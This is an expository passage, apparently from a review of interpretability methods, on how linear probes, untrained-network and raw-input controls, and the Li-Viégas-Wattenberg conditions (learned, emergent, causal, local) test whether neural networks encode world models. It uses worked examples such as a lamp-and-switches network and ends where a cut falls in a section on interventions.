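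The argument is sound, but it has an awkward consequence, which Pimentel and colleagues accept. Processing an input can't add information to it, so a network's activations never contain more information about a concept than the input did. In the group networks, for example, the pair (*a*, *b*) already determines whether both elements belong to a subgroup. If only the amount of information mattered, no network could learn anything about subgroups. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that the field needs a proper definition of "ease of extraction".

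Someone who wants to reuse a network cares how easily a probe can extract information from it. A scientist with only 200 labelled crystals can't train the best possible probe, and wants activations from which a simple one can learn the band gap. A more flexible probe can even do worse when examples are scarce. In *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026), linear probes detected bias in 69 of 72 cases, MLP probes in 53, and another type of nonlinear probe in 46.

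The choice of probe can greatly change the result. *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (Punzo, Caselli and colleagues, 2026) tested whether video networks encode physical plausibility, using pairs of similar videos with opposite answers. On the network V-JEPA, a linear probe got both videos right in 47.5% of pairs, an MLP in 87.7%, and a probe with its own attention layers in 95.0%. The attention probe received the whole sequence of vectors for each video, while the other two received only their average, so some of its advantage may come from information lost in averaging.

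Selectivity alone isn't enough to choose a probe. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe that works by prompting the language model scored 74.48% on random part-of-speech tags, within 20 points of its score on the real ones. By this measure it was the least selective probe in the comparison, although other tests suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that a representation can't help a probe predict random labels. A language model's vectors encode which word they belong to, and this helps with any task that assigns tags to words.

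### Raw inputs and untrained networks

A raw-input control fits the same kind of probe to the data before the network has processed it. In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) include one that undercuts a seemingly impressive result. They used three standard collections of computer-generated images and generated a fourth, SVG-World, whose cartoon scenes contain four people and two animals at known positions. On each collection, they fitted linear probes to DINOv3-B/16 (a vision network pretrained on images without labels), the same architecture with random weights, and the images themselves (shrunk to 32 × 32 pixels). They scored each probe by its R² for predicting the quantities that generated each image, such as position, size and colour.

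| Images | Raw pixels | Untrained network | Pretrained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVG-World | 0.995 | 0.66 | 0.91 |
| 3D Shapes | 0.998 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| dSprites | 0.50 | 0.16 | 0.42 |
| MPI3D | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.85 |

On SVG-World, a probe could read the positions of people and animals almost perfectly from the pixels. The pretrained network lost a little of this information and the untrained network lost more, so pretraining helped preserve the positions. If we had compared only the two networks, we might have concluded that pretraining taught the network to locate people and animals. MPI3D was the only dataset where the pretrained network made the quantities easier to read than they were in the image. The comparison with pixels is slightly unfair to the networks, because the pixel probe had 3,072 numbers per image and the network probes had 768.

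The random-initialisation baseline, the score of a probe on the untrained network, can be too low if the probe's penalty on large weights doesn't suit that network. Kutluozen and colleagues at first used the same fixed penalty for the pretrained and untrained networks, and the untrained one scored only 0.33 on SVG-World. Its activations vary much less than the pretrained network's, so a probe needs larger weights to use them, and the penalty kept those weights small. When they chose the penalty separately for each network, the untrained network's score doubled to 0.66, and the gap between the two networks shrank from 0.55 to 0.25.

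Some results hold up well against this baseline. *Transformers Can Implement Preconditioned Richardson Iteration for In-Context Gaussian Kernel Regression* (2026) reports that linear probes on successive layers of a transformer get closer and closer to the solution of a regression problem. The probes might have produced this trend themselves, so the researchers replaced the trained network with a random one, first keeping the old probes and then retraining them. In both cases the error stayed near its value at the first layer. In *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026), linear probes had to separate two classes of input for each of 164 concepts. Their median accuracy was 0.65 on an untrained language model and 0.998 at the first trained checkpoint. It was 0.999 by the end of training, so accuracy could show that the model had learned the distinctions, but not how its representation of them developed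 after that first checkpoint.

Selectivity sometimes differs between a trained and an untrained network even when their similar accuracy suggests that training contributed almost nothing. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe scored 96.6% on ELMo's second layer and 96.3% on an untrained version of the network, but its selectivity was 31.4 on the trained layer and only 20.6 on the untrained network. They explain that word identity is easy to read from the untrained network, and that probes there rely on it heavily. Word identity is harder to read from the trained second layer, they argue, so a probe there needs to use something closer to grammar.

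### Keeping related items together

These comparisons also depend on how the researcher splits the examples into training and test sets. If a word occurs a hundred times and the split is random, it will probably appear in both sets, so the probe can reuse a memorised tag. Putting every occurrence of a word in the same set prevents this. The random tags of the test words are then unpredictable, but a probe that has learned something general about nouns can still apply it. Konda faced the same problem with elliptic curves, many of which had the same traces as related curves in the training data.

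*Exemplar Retrieval Without Overhypothesis Induction* (2026) shows that a probe can score well on familiar items even when the network has stored those items without learning the rule behind them. The researchers trained small language models on text in which each noun went with a particular shape. A linear probe recovered the right shape from the models' activations 99.2% of the time, against 11.5% when the researchers shuffled which shape belonged to which noun. But every noun in the probe's test had been in the models' training data, and the models did no better than chance when they had to extend the pattern to new nouns.

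### Four controls on one network

*FactoryBench* (2026), a benchmark on industrial robots, combines all of these precautions. It mainly tests whether language models can interpret sensor readings, and most do badly. A wrong answer might mean the model has no internal representation of the fault, or that it has one its answer doesn't reflect. To find out which, the researchers fed readings to Qwen3-4B, an open language model, and trained linear probes on its frozen activations. One probe predicted whether the robot had a fault, and another predicted which of six faults it had.

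The researchers trained matching probes on shuffled labels, on an untrained copy of the network, and on simple statistics of the raw signal, such as each sensor's mean and maximum. They kept all readings from each robot run on the same side of the train-test split. They also asked the model the same questions directly.

| Accuracy | Is there a fault? | Which of six faults? |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the trained network | 0.83 | 0.49 |
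| Probe on the untrained network | 0.84 | 0.52 |
| Probe on raw-signal statistics | 0.83 | 0.30 |
| The model's own answers | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| Guessing at random | 0.50 | 0.17 |

The fault detector's score is no evidence that the model learned anything about faults, because averages and maxima of the raw signal reveal a fault just as well as the model's activations do. With shuffled labels as the only control, the detector would have looked like a success. Its selectivity was 0.34, but that means the control probe was close to chance, which an unstructured shuffle more or less guarantees.

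The result for the type of fault shows why the untrained network is needed as well. Averaged over three repetitions, probes on the trained and untrained networks both scored 0.45. Without the untrained network, a researcher would have seen only that the trained network's probe beat the raw-signal statistics, 0.49 to 0.30, and might have credited the model with some understanding of faults. Passing the readings through a large random network somehow makes the type of fault easier to identify than it is from a few summary statistics.

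The test sets were small, with 151 examples for the presence of a fault and 61 for its type, so the experiment could have missed a modest benefit of training. The experiment also covered only one model.

### Why random features can be enough

Kutluozen and colleagues explain the success of untrained networks with a classical result about random features. Imagine that a network's activations are *d* functions of the input *x*, written ψ(*x*; ω<sub>1</sub>) to ψ(*x*; ω<sub>*d*</sub>), whose parameters ω someone drew at random and never trained. If a concept *z* is smooth enough, it equals a weighted average over all the functions that could have been drawn:

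*z*(*x*) = E<sub>ω</sub>[β(ω) ψ(*x*; ω)],

where the weighting β depends on the concept. The network contains only *d* of these functions, but they are a random sample. The sample average

*ẑ*(*x*) = (1/*d*) Σ β(ω<sub>*i*</sub>) ψ(*x*; ω<sub>*i*</sub>)

therefore comes close to *z*(*x*), much as a poll of randomly chosen voters comes close to the opinion of the whole country. This average is a weighted sum of activations, which is exactly what a linear probe computes.

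The expected squared error is at most *K*²*R*²/*d*, where *K* is the largest value a feature can take and *R* measures how complicated the concept is for features of this type. With *K* = 1 and *R* = 3, the error is at most 0.1 with 90 features and at most 0.01 with 900. Nothing in the network depends on the concept, so all the information about it comes from the probe, through β.

The theorem guarantees that suitable weights exist, but it does not guarantee that a probe can find them from a small number of labels. A complicated concept may also need far more features than a real network has. DINOv3-B/16 has 768 features, and its untrained version did much worse than the pretrained one on SVG-World, especially at locating the two small animals.

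### A stricter standard

Since a linear probe can succeed on random features, Kutluozen and colleagues define something more demanding, which they call a linear world model. The idea is that the concepts should account for most of the variation in the activations, where a successful probe only requires them to be in there somewhere. Let *f*(*x*) be the activation vector and *z̃*(*x*) the list of concepts, rescaled so that each has variance 1 and no two are correlated. The network is a linear world model of these concepts, with residual level σ², if

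*f*(*x*) = *W* *z̃*(*x*) + μ + ε(*x*),

where *W* is a fixed matrix and μ a constant vector. The remainder ε must be uncorrelated with the concepts, and its average squared length can be at most σ² times the variance that the concepts contribute. When σ² is zero, the activations are just a stretched and rotated copy of the concepts.

They propose three diagnostics for this. Reverse predictivity runs the probe backwards, predicting the activations from the concepts:

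R²<sub>rev</sub> = 1 − E‖*f*(*x*) − *W*<sub>rev</sub>*z*(*x*) − μ‖² / E‖*f*(*x*) − E*f*‖²,

where least squares determines *W*<sub>rev</sub> and μ. Suppose a network has 100 uncorrelated activations, each with variance 1. Two of them equal the two concepts of interest, and the other 98 have nothing to do with them. An ordinary, forward probe can copy out the two relevant activations and reach an R² of 1. The reverse R² is only 2/100 = 0.02.

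Two concepts can account for variation in at most two directions, so the reverse R² can't exceed the share of variance in the network's two most variable directions. Kutluozen and colleagues call this share the ceiling and report what fraction of it the concepts reach. They also report the raw value, which is necessary because the ceiling itself can be very low. The invented network's ceiling is also 0.02, so two minor concepts would reach 100% of it.

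Spectral concentration uses only the representation's most variable directions, as many as there are independent concepts. It rescales these directions to equal variance and measures how much of that variance the concepts predict. A score near 1 means that the network's main directions of variation are linear functions of the concepts.

The remaining diagnostic is an out-of-distribution test, in which the researcher trains a probe under one condition, such as one style of drawing, and tests it under another. If the probe relied on peculiarities of the first style, it will fail on the second.

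### The simulation

Kutluozen and colleagues first tried the diagnostics on networks for which they knew the right answer. They drew two random numbers between −1 and 1 and converted them into 256 inputs using random cosine functions. Two-layer networks then turned the inputs into activations. The researchers left some of these networks untrained and trained the others to report the two original numbers through a linear output layer.

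The forward R² of the untrained networks rose with their width and was close to 1 by a width of about 100. From that width on, a linear probe could not distinguish them from trained networks. The untrained networks' reverse R², however, levelled off near 0.2. Some of that probably comes directly from the input, since the two numbers already account for about 25% of the variance in the 256 cosines.

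The trained networks' reverse R² depended on weight decay, a penalty on large weights. At a width of 1,024, it was 0.99 with strong weight decay and 0.78 without, although the forward R² was 1.000 in both cases. If a network encodes a concept in a direction that varies very little, its output layer needs large weights to amplify the signal. Weight decay penalizes those weights, which pushes the concepts into the directions that vary most. Both networks had learned the two numbers perfectly, so a reverse R² below 1 does not mean that a network has failed to learn something.

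The other two diagnostics worked less well on wide networks. The spectral concentration of the untrained networks rose to 0.71 at a width of 1,024. When the researchers trained probes on pairs of numbers near the centre of the range and tested them further out, wide untrained networks also came close to the trained ones.

### Six vision transformers

Kutluozen and colleagues tested six pretrained vision transformers on SVG-World. The four DINO networks learned from unlabelled images, DeiT learned to classify images, and CLIP learned to match images with captions. The concepts were the 12 coordinates of the people and animals. For the out-of-distribution test, the researchers drew every kind of scene in two styles, underwater and Wild West. The last column gives the correlation between predicted and true positions when they trained a probe on one style and tested it on the other. Each cell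 gives the result for the pretrained network, then for its untrained counterpart.

| Network | Forward R² | Reverse R² | Share of ceiling | Correlation across styles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3-S/16 | 0.86 / 0.45 | 0.257 / 0.023 | 0.38 / 0.04 | 0.47 / 0.09 |
| DINOv3-B/16 | 0.91 / 0.66 | 0.188 / 0.023 | 0.31 / 0.04 | 0.46 / 0.10 |
| DINOv3-L/16 | 0.91 / 0.74 | 0.169 / 0.024 | 0.26 / 0.05 | 0.48 / 0.06 |
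| DINOv2-B/14 | 0.91 / 0.58 | 0.224 / 0.028 | 0.35 / 0.05 | 0.34 / 0.07 |
| DeiT-B/16 | 0.89 / 0.55 | 0.186 / 0.020 | 0.27 / 0.04 | 0.26 / 0.02 |
| CLIP-B/16 | 0.87 / 0.45 | 0.174 / 0.020 | 0.27 / 0.04 | 0.34 / 0.31 |

The pretrained networks clearly differ from random ones. Positions account for roughly seven to eleven times as much of their variance, and spectral concentration is higher by a factor of five or more. This is better evidence of learning than the forward scores, on which raw pixels beat every network in the table. But none of the six is close to a linear world model, since positions account for at most 38% of the variance they could. The result across styles is also less uniform than the others, because probes on CLIP transferred only slightly better than probes on its untrained counterpart.

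There is little reason to expect these networks to be linear world models. The 12 coordinates were chosen after the networks had been trained for other purposes, and a network useful for many tasks has to represent much more than the positions of cartoon animals. The three sizes of DINOv3 fit this explanation. From the smallest to the largest, the forward R² rises from 0.86 to 0.91 while the reverse R² falls from 0.257 to 0.169. The larger networks encode the positions more accurately, but the positions account for a smaller share of their variance. Anyone who wants to reuse a network for several tasks might well prefer the larger one.

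High scores can also mislead, because an untrained network whose representations stay close to its input can score well without having learned anything. On dSprites, the untrained DINOv3-B/16 had a reverse R² of 0.61, and the pretrained one had 0.09. On 3D Shapes, the scores were 0.67 and 0.11. Images in both datasets show a single object against a plain background, so the object's position, size and colour account for much of the variation in the pixels. The raw pixels of 3D Shapes have a reverse R² of 0.84.

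Kutluozen and colleagues treat high scores on the diagnostics as necessary, but not sufficient, for showing that a network has a linear world model of the chosen concepts. Which of two networks comes out ahead can also depend on how the researcher encodes the concepts as numbers. On 3D Shapes, the untrained DINOv3-B/16 was ahead of the pretrained one by 0.56 when angles and hues were encoded as pairs of sines and cosines, but the pretrained network was ahead by 0.08 when every quantity was a plain number.

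### Concepts that linear tests miss

A network without a linear world model may still represent the concept in another way. Hue, for example, runs around a colour wheel, so its largest value is next to its smallest. When Kutluozen and colleagues probed DINOv3 for the hue of cartoon faces, the predictions went wrong at both ends of the scale because the probe's weighted sum can't jump from 1 back to 0.

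The network that Nanda and colleagues trained to add modulo 113 is a more extreme case. It represents each number *a* by its angle on each of five circles. Suppose that its activations were exactly cos(*wa*) and sin(*wa*), where *w* is the frequency for each circle. Any one circle would then be enough to identify *a*, because no two numbers share an angle on it. But neighbouring numbers lie far apart on the circles, and the best linear probe for the value of *a* has an R² below 0.01. The reverse R², for predicting the activations from *a*, is lower still. A researcher who relied on these tests would wrongly conclude that the activations don't encode the input.

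Different labels would give the opposite result. A linear probe with a separate output for each of the 113 numbers can give candidate *c* the score cos(*w*(*a* − *c*)), which is a weighted sum of cos(*wa*) and sin(*wa*). This score is largest when *c* equals *a*, so the probe would be right every time. Trying more than one way of encoding a concept as labels is therefore worthwhile before concluding that the concept is missing.

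Curvature can matter much less in practice. In *Curvature Mismatch and Local Errors in Galaxy Property Estimation*, Lutterbach, Hoy and colleagues (2026) fitted linear probes to the activations of five vision networks for 86,471 galaxies to predict properties such as brightness and stellar mass. They then let the probe's weights adapt to how the activations curve around each type of galaxy. This raised R² within each neighbourhood by only 0.006 to 0.010, and less than half of the gain came from the curvature.

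A linear probe can also fail even when the network encodes every concept linearly. In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) consider superposition, where a network represents more concepts than it has activations. Each concept adds its own direction to the activation vector, but the directions overlap, so a weighted sum chosen to detect one concept also includes interference from others. If only a few concepts are active at a time, a nonlinear method can still identify them. For a million concepts with 100 active at once, they estimate that nonlinear recovery needs about 920 activations and linear recovery about 20,000. Both figures come from scaling formulas with the unknown constants set to 1, so only the rough size of the difference is meaningful. A typical transformer, with 4,096 activations, falls between the two.

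Researchers can look for such concepts by comparing a linear probe with a more flexible one, as Stepurko and Laulainen did for the band gap. *Probing Low-Level Acoustic Attribute Encoding in CLAP Audio Embeddings* (2026) does this for properties of sound and treats the difference between the two probes' scores as a measure of how nonlinear the encoding is. But if the difference is just as large on an untrained network, it is not evidence that the network learned anything.

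## What conditions must a concept meet besides being readable?

Controls can show that training made a concept easier to read from a network, but the finding may still be trivial, because the input may already have contained the concept or the network's task may have been to output it. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) define a world model as a simple readable representation of the state of whatever produced the data, which is a weaker notion than the linear world model of Kutluozen and colleagues. They then add conditions to exclude such trivial cases.

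### From the world to a model of it

The network's input comes from a world *W*, such as a real living room. An observation function α, in this example a camera on a robot vacuum cleaner, turns the state of the world into an input *x*. The network *f* turns *x* into an output, the commands to the robot's motors. The network can be split at some layer into two parts. The first part, *f*<sub>1</sub>, computes the internal representation *z* from *x*, and the second part, *f*<sub>2</sub>, computes the output from *z*, so *f*(*x*) = *f*<sub>2</sub>(*f*<sub>1</sub>(*x*)).

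The model *M* might be the robot's position on a floor plan. There are two ways to get there from the living room. One is to go through the camera and the first part of the network, and then apply a probe *g*. The other is to look at the room and mark the position directly, which is a function φ from *W* to *M*. The network contains the world model if both give the same result for every state *w* of the world:

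*g*(*f*<sub>1</sub>(α(*w*))) = φ(*w*).

Every network would satisfy this if *g* and φ could be any functions, since one could pick an arbitrary *g* and define φ as its output. Li and colleagues therefore require both functions to come from classes of simple functions fixed in advance. The class for *g* might be weighted sums, or the value of a single neuron. The class for φ is often just the functions that a person can understand and apply, for instance by labelling examples.

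The definition does not mention how well the network performs. A program could predict every tic-tac-toe position perfectly from a table of move sequences, and Li and colleagues see no point in calling that a model of the game. In practice, networks that perform better do not always do better on tests of internal structure. In *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026), which studies networks that navigate a map of streets, smaller models had better behavioural scores, but a larger one did better on a test of whether its internal representation of location affects its moves.

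Their main example from a real network is the "sentiment neuron". In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a 4,096-unit network to predict the next byte (roughly, the next character) of Amazon reviews. One unit turned out to track whether a review was positive or negative. A threshold on this unit alone classified film reviews with 92.30% accuracy, compared with 92.88% for a classifier using all 4,096 units. Here *W* includes the reviewers and their feelings, α is the writing and collecting of reviews, φ is a human judgement of the sentiment, and *g* reads off one unit.

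### Learned: not already in the input

A world model is learned if no function *h* of the input *x* that is as simple as *g* satisfies *h*(*x*) = *g*(*f*<sub>1</sub>(*x*)). The raw-input control tests this. The positions of the cartoon figures in SVG-World fail this test because a linear probe could read them from the pixels.

Whether the sentiment neuron passes depends on what counts as simple. No single byte reveals the sentiment of a review, so the neuron passes if *h* can depend on only one coordinate of the input. But a weighted sum of word and phrase counts is simple too. On a large set of Yelp reviews, a linear classifier given the 500,000 most frequent phrases of up to five words scored 95.64%, slightly more than the 95.22% of a linear classifier on the network's units. The network's advantage was that its accuracy had nearly levelled off after about ten labelled reviews. Someone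 who wants to reuse the network may care more about that than about whether it strictly learned sentiment.

The phrase classifier also had over a hundred times as many weights. Li and colleagues recognise that functions of the input and of the activations may not be comparable when the two differ so much in size. They suggest replacing *f*<sub>1</sub> with a random function whose output is the same size as *z*, similar to the random-initialisation baseline.

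Inputs can already contain sophisticated concepts. One example is word co-occurrence, meaning how often each pair of words appears close together. Texts about Lyon and Marseille share a lot of vocabulary, so these counts already contain a rough map of cities, and a network that received the counts as input would not have to learn the map.

This matters for a well-known claim about language models. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, used linear probes to read the coordinates of places and the dates of historical figures from Llama-2's activations. They knew of earlier studies that had recovered geography from word statistics, but those covered only a few hundred well-known cities and found fairly weak correlations. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, repeated the test on their data with static vectors, which summarise the words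 that appear near a given word and stay the same in every context. One kind had a vector for each word, averaged over the words in a name. Another had a vector for each Wikipedia article, which distinguished places with the same name, such as the different Springfields.

| Probe on | R² for latitude / longitude | Median error (km) | R² for year of death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word vectors (GloVe) | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 | 0.54 |
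| Wikipedia article vectors | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 | 0.80 |
| Pythia-2.8B, a language model | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 | 0.74 |
| Llama-2-7B, a language model | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 | 0.82 |

The article vectors predict year of death about as well as Llama-2 and roughly match Pythia's R² for coordinates, though both language models locate a typical place much more precisely. R² depends mostly on getting the country right. Guessing the average location of a place's true country would score about 0.96, and within countries even Llama-2's predictions correlate only weakly with the true positions (0.36 for latitude and 0.24 for longitude). Word associations identify countries and regions well. For example, the names of places further east have vectors closer to British spellings such as "organising" and "centred". *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) proposes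 that the map-like structure arises because how often two place names occur together depends mainly on the distance between the places.

Read strictly, the definition probably counts Llama-2's coordinates as learned, because the model's input is a name, and the spelling of a name only hints at where the place is. The comparison raises a different question about whether the model learned anything beyond a good summary of which words go together. Barenholtz says the results cannot fully settle this.

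### Takens's reconstruction theorem

The other example from Li and colleagues concerns measurements over time. Imagine a weight bouncing on a spring. Its state consists of a position and a velocity, but a sensor records only the position, at intervals of τ seconds. If the spring oscillates at angular frequency ω, two successive readings *x*<sub>1</sub> and *x*<sub>2</sub> give the velocity at the first reading:

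*v* = ω(*x*<sub>2</sub> − *x*<sub>1</sub> cos ωτ) / sin ωτ.

For a fixed spring and interval (with sin ωτ not zero), the velocity is a weighted sum of the two readings. If a network receives both readings, a linear probe may well be able to read the velocity perfectly from one of its layers. This would not be evidence of learning, because a linear probe could also read the velocity from the input.

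Takens's theorem extends the idea to far more complicated systems. As Gutman (2015) states it in *Takens' embedding theorem with a continuous observable*, the system's state *x* lies in a compact space of dimension *d*, and a smooth, reversible rule *T* moves it forward by one step. An experimenter measures a single quantity *h*. For a generic choice of *T* and *h*, the list of 2*d* + 1 readings

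*h*(*x*), *h*(*Tx*), …, *h*(*T*<sup>2*d*</sup>*x*)

is an embedding of the state space, so different states always give different lists. If the state has three dimensions, seven readings of one quantity are enough. "Generic" rules out unlucky measurements. For instance, someone who records only how far a pendulum is from vertical can never tell left from right.

A long enough window of readings is already a smoothly distorted copy of the full state. Finding such a copy in the activations of a network trained to predict the next reading is therefore less impressive than it might look.

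The theorem does not guarantee that the state is easy to read from the window. *Stabilizing Embedology* (2016) points out that the map may send nearby states far apart and distant states close together. If a linear probe can read the state from a network's activations but not from the window, the network has done something useful, and the state counts as learned with respect to linear functions.

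Ostrow, Eisen and Fiete (2024), in *Delay Embedding Theory of Neural Sequence Models*, tested this kind of reconstruction in small transformers and state-space models, another type of sequence network. Both learned to reconstruct variables missing from their noisy input. The state-space models did this better than the transformers even at initialisation, so the random-initialisation baseline matters here too.

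### Emergent: not already in the output

Li and colleagues call a world model emergent if no function *h* as simple as *g* can recover it from the network's output, meaning that no such *h* satisfies *h*(*f*<sub>2</sub>(*z*)) = *g*(*z*). Some other researchers use "emergent" for abilities that appear suddenly during training. A network trained to report a text's sentiment must represent sentiment somewhere, so finding it there is unsurprising. Radford and colleagues' result is interesting because they found sentiment in a network trained only to predict the next byte.

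In the networks of Kvinge and colleagues, membership of the alternating subgroup is emergent, because whether both inputs were even cannot be determined from the answer alone. It is less clear whether log *L*(*E*, 1) is emergent in Konda's elliptic-curve networks, because the networks' confidence may track it. It would not be emergent if a linear probe on the networks' two output scores could predict it nearly as well as a probe on the 128 activations.

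### Causal and causally complete

A concept can be learned and emergent without affecting the output. Li and colleagues call a model causally complete if it determines the output entirely, that is, if some function φ<sub>2</sub> satisfies φ<sub>2</sub>(*g*(*z*)) = *f*<sub>2</sub>(*z*). They suggest this may be possible for networks like the one Nanda and colleagues trained on modular addition, where the position of *a* + *b* on a few dials determines the score of every answer.

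But a complete model can easily fail to be emergent. Suppose the dials give answer *c* the score cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), summed over several frequencies *w*. If we multiply each answer's score by cos(*wc*) for one of these frequencies and sum over all 113 answers, the other frequencies cancel. This leaves (113/2) cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)), which is the dial position times a constant, so a weighted sum of the outputs recovers the model. A model that fully explains the output can be emergent only if the last step loses information or is too complicated for a simple function to undo.

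For most networks, Li and colleagues expect something weaker. A causal world model determines one aspect of the output, which they express as

*h*(*f*<sub>2</sub>(*z*)) = φ<sub>2</sub>(*g*(*z*)),

where *h* now picks out that aspect. Radford and colleagues fixed the sentiment unit at 1 or −1 while the network wrote reviews. At 1 it wrote positive reviews, and at −1 it wrote negative ones, although some of these contained positive sentences too. The unit therefore affects the sentiment of the text, but it usually cannot determine the next character.

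This equation should also hold for activations that no ordinary input produces. If it only had to hold on ordinary inputs, a spare copy of the concept that later layers don't use would pass, because on those inputs it always matches the copy they do use. Interventions like the one on the sentiment unit can distinguish the two copies.

### Local: valid for part of the world

Li and colleagues call a world model local if the equations hold only for some subset *W*′ of the world's states. Their example is a language model that other researchers had tuned on descriptions of actions in a small, restricted setting. Those researchers found an internal representation of the setting's state, but there was no evidence that it helped explain the model's behaviour on other text. Li and colleagues suspect that local world models are the most one can hope to find in general-purpose systems.

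The sentiment neuron may also be local. Radford and colleagues suggest that their network did less well on Yelp because business reviews mention things like hospitality and location, which do not come up in product reviews.

### The checklist on an invented network

Imagine a room whose lamp is wired to two switches, *a* and *b*, each either down (0) or up (1). The lamp is on when exactly one switch is up, and it adds 300 lux (a unit of illumination) to the daylight *d*, which ranges from 0 to 1,000 lux. A network receives *a*, *b* and *d* and predicts the brightness of the room. It has four hidden units:

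- *z*<sub>1</sub> = max(0, *a* − *b*)
- *z*<sub>2</sub> = max(0, *b* − *a*)
- *z*<sub>3</sub> = *d*
- *z*<sub>4</sub> = max(0, *a* + *b* − 1)

The network's output is 300*z*<sub>1</sub> + 300*z*<sub>2</sub> + *z*<sub>3</sub>, so the fourth unit has no effect on it. Here, a "simple" function is a weighted sum plus a constant. Such functions can read all four concepts below perfectly from the hidden units.

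| Concept | Read from | Learned? | Emergent? | Causal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The lamp is on | *z*<sub>1</sub> + *z*<sub>2</sub> | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Daylight | *z*<sub>3</sub> | No | Yes | Yes |
| Total brightness | 300*z*<sub>1</sub> + 300*z*<sub>2</sub> + *z*<sub>3</sub> | Yes | No | Yes |
| Both switches are up | *z*<sub>4</sub> | Yes | Yes | No |

Only the state of the lamp passes every test. No weighted sum of *a*, *b* and *d* gives it, and neither does the output, since 500 lux could mean 500 lux of daylight, or 200 lux of daylight plus 300 from the lamp. If both switches are down and a researcher raises *z*<sub>1</sub> from 0 to 1, the predicted brightness correctly rises by 300 lux. Changing *z*<sub>4</sub> does not affect the prediction, so a researcher who relied on probes alone would wrongly conclude that the network predicts brightness by checking whether both switches are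 up.

The model of the lamp is also local. During a power cut, the lamp is off regardless of the switches' positions, but *z*<sub>1</sub> + *z*<sub>2</sub> still equals 1 when one switch is up.

### What the conditions leave open

Real networks are only approximately right, and Li and colleagues intend their equations to hold approximately. They say the closeness required depends on the context. This is a bigger problem for the conditions that say no simple function exists, because a poor approximation nearly always exists. Take "both switches are up" in the invented network. If all four combinations of switches are equally common, the best weighted sum of the inputs predicts this concept with an R² of 0.67. If simple functions may include a threshold, checking whether *a* + *b* exceeds 1.5 gives the right answer every time, so the concept no longer counts as learned. Reporting the raw-input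 control's score next to the probe's would be more informative than giving a yes or no.

A network may also combine a world model with rules of thumb that work only in some situations. Li and colleagues say that an approximate fit should then count as evidence for a world model that explains part of the network's behaviour. They mention that a network trained on the board game Othello represents the board but also relies on such rules.

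They leave the effects of actions to future work, so by their definition the vacuum cleaner's network can have a world model that gives the robot's position but not where the robot would end up if it turned left. *Beyond World Models* (Gupta and Pruthi, 2025) uses a stricter definition that includes the rules by which states change.

Finally, a person has to choose the concepts. Gupta and Pruthi illustrate the difficulty with a thought experiment by Douglas Hofstadter, in which chains of falling dominoes work as a computer that tests whether a number is prime. When the input is 641, one domino never falls. Someone who tracked every domino could say that its neighbours never fell either, but the real explanation is that 641 is prime. One could add primality to the list of states, but Gupta and Pruthi object that a framework that can accommodate any concept like this explains less and is harder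 to falsify.

The objection is weaker against Li and colleagues, whose definition allows primality at first and then imposes further tests. Primality would fail one of these tests because the domino computer outputs it. Divisibility by 3 would be a better candidate, since learning that a number is not prime does not tell you whether 3 divides it. But the definition does not help us think of such concepts.

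### Does a network with a world model understand anything?

Li and colleagues advise against asking whether a network "understands" its input because they expect the question to cause misunderstandings. Gupta and Pruthi do not define the word either, but they argue that a world model is not enough for the kind of understanding people have. They cite Henri Poincaré's observation that one can check every step of a proof without seeing why the steps come in that order. They also use Karl Popper's example of Niels Bohr, who explained why atoms emit light only at sharply defined frequencies by proposing that electrons jump between fixed orbits. Popper thought that someone who can picture the orbits but has never heard of the problem Bohr was trying to solve does not understand the theory.

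Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, defines a more modest kind of understanding that a machine could have. A system understands a property of some target if it meets four conditions:

- It contains an adequate model of some aspect of the target.
- The model tracks the property without memorising it.
- Stable "bridge principles" connect the model to the target, such as the rule that matches each input token to a square on a board.
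- The system can use the model to derive at least approximate claims about the property.

Freeborn splits a network into a representation and a readout, as Li and colleagues do. The Othello network would count as a success under both accounts, but they differ on several other cases.

Linear probes can read the band gap fairly well from the networks that Stepurko and Laulainen studied, and neither network outputs it, so on Li and colleagues' account it could well be part of an emergent world model. Freeborn would say that the networks do not understand band gaps, because a probe that an investigator trains afterwards is not part of the system. But if someone attached the probe permanently, so that the system reported a band gap for every crystal, the combined system might count as understanding them. This focus on the whole system suits the question of reuse fairly well, since reusing a network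 means building a new system around it.

Freeborn also proposes testing for memorisation by changing features of the target that should not affect the property and checking that the system's answers stay the same. Li and colleagues have no such condition, so a language model that had stored each city's location separately, without any general pattern, could satisfy all their definitions.

On modular addition, Freeborn's standard is easier to meet than Li and colleagues'. For Freeborn, the property in question is the correct answer, and a network that has learned the general rule understands it. Under Li and colleagues' definitions, the answer is not emergent because it is the network's output.

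The widest gap concerns properties of a network's function as a whole. Freeborn trained a network on 262,144 points in space to predict a quantity that equals zero exactly on the surface of a torus, a doughnut shape. The surface where the trained network's output was zero had one hole, as a torus does, although the training data included no information labelled as being about holes. Freeborn counts this as understanding, but is inconsistent about whether the procedure that extracts the surface and counts its holes belongs to the system or to the investigator. If it belongs to the investigator, the system never derives a claim about holes and fails Freeborn's last condition. Li and colleagues' definition does not fit the case at all, because their *g* reads a concept from the activations for one input. The torus is the same for every input in this experiment, so a probe could always output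 "one hole" without using the activations.

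## Does the network use the concepts it encodes?

A probe cannot answer this question, so researchers intervene on the network's activations and see how the output changes.

### How an intervention works

Suppose a network predicts how a pendulum will move, and a linear probe can read the pendulum's energy from one of its layers. If the network uses this energy, replacing it with the energy of a faster pendulum should change the prediction accordingly. Liao and Cao (2026), in *The Objective Decides*, make the replacement by running the network on the original input *s* and on a second input *s*′, the donor. They scale the probe's weights to get a vector *û* of length 1. They then move the activations for *s* along *û* until the probe's reading matches the donor's:

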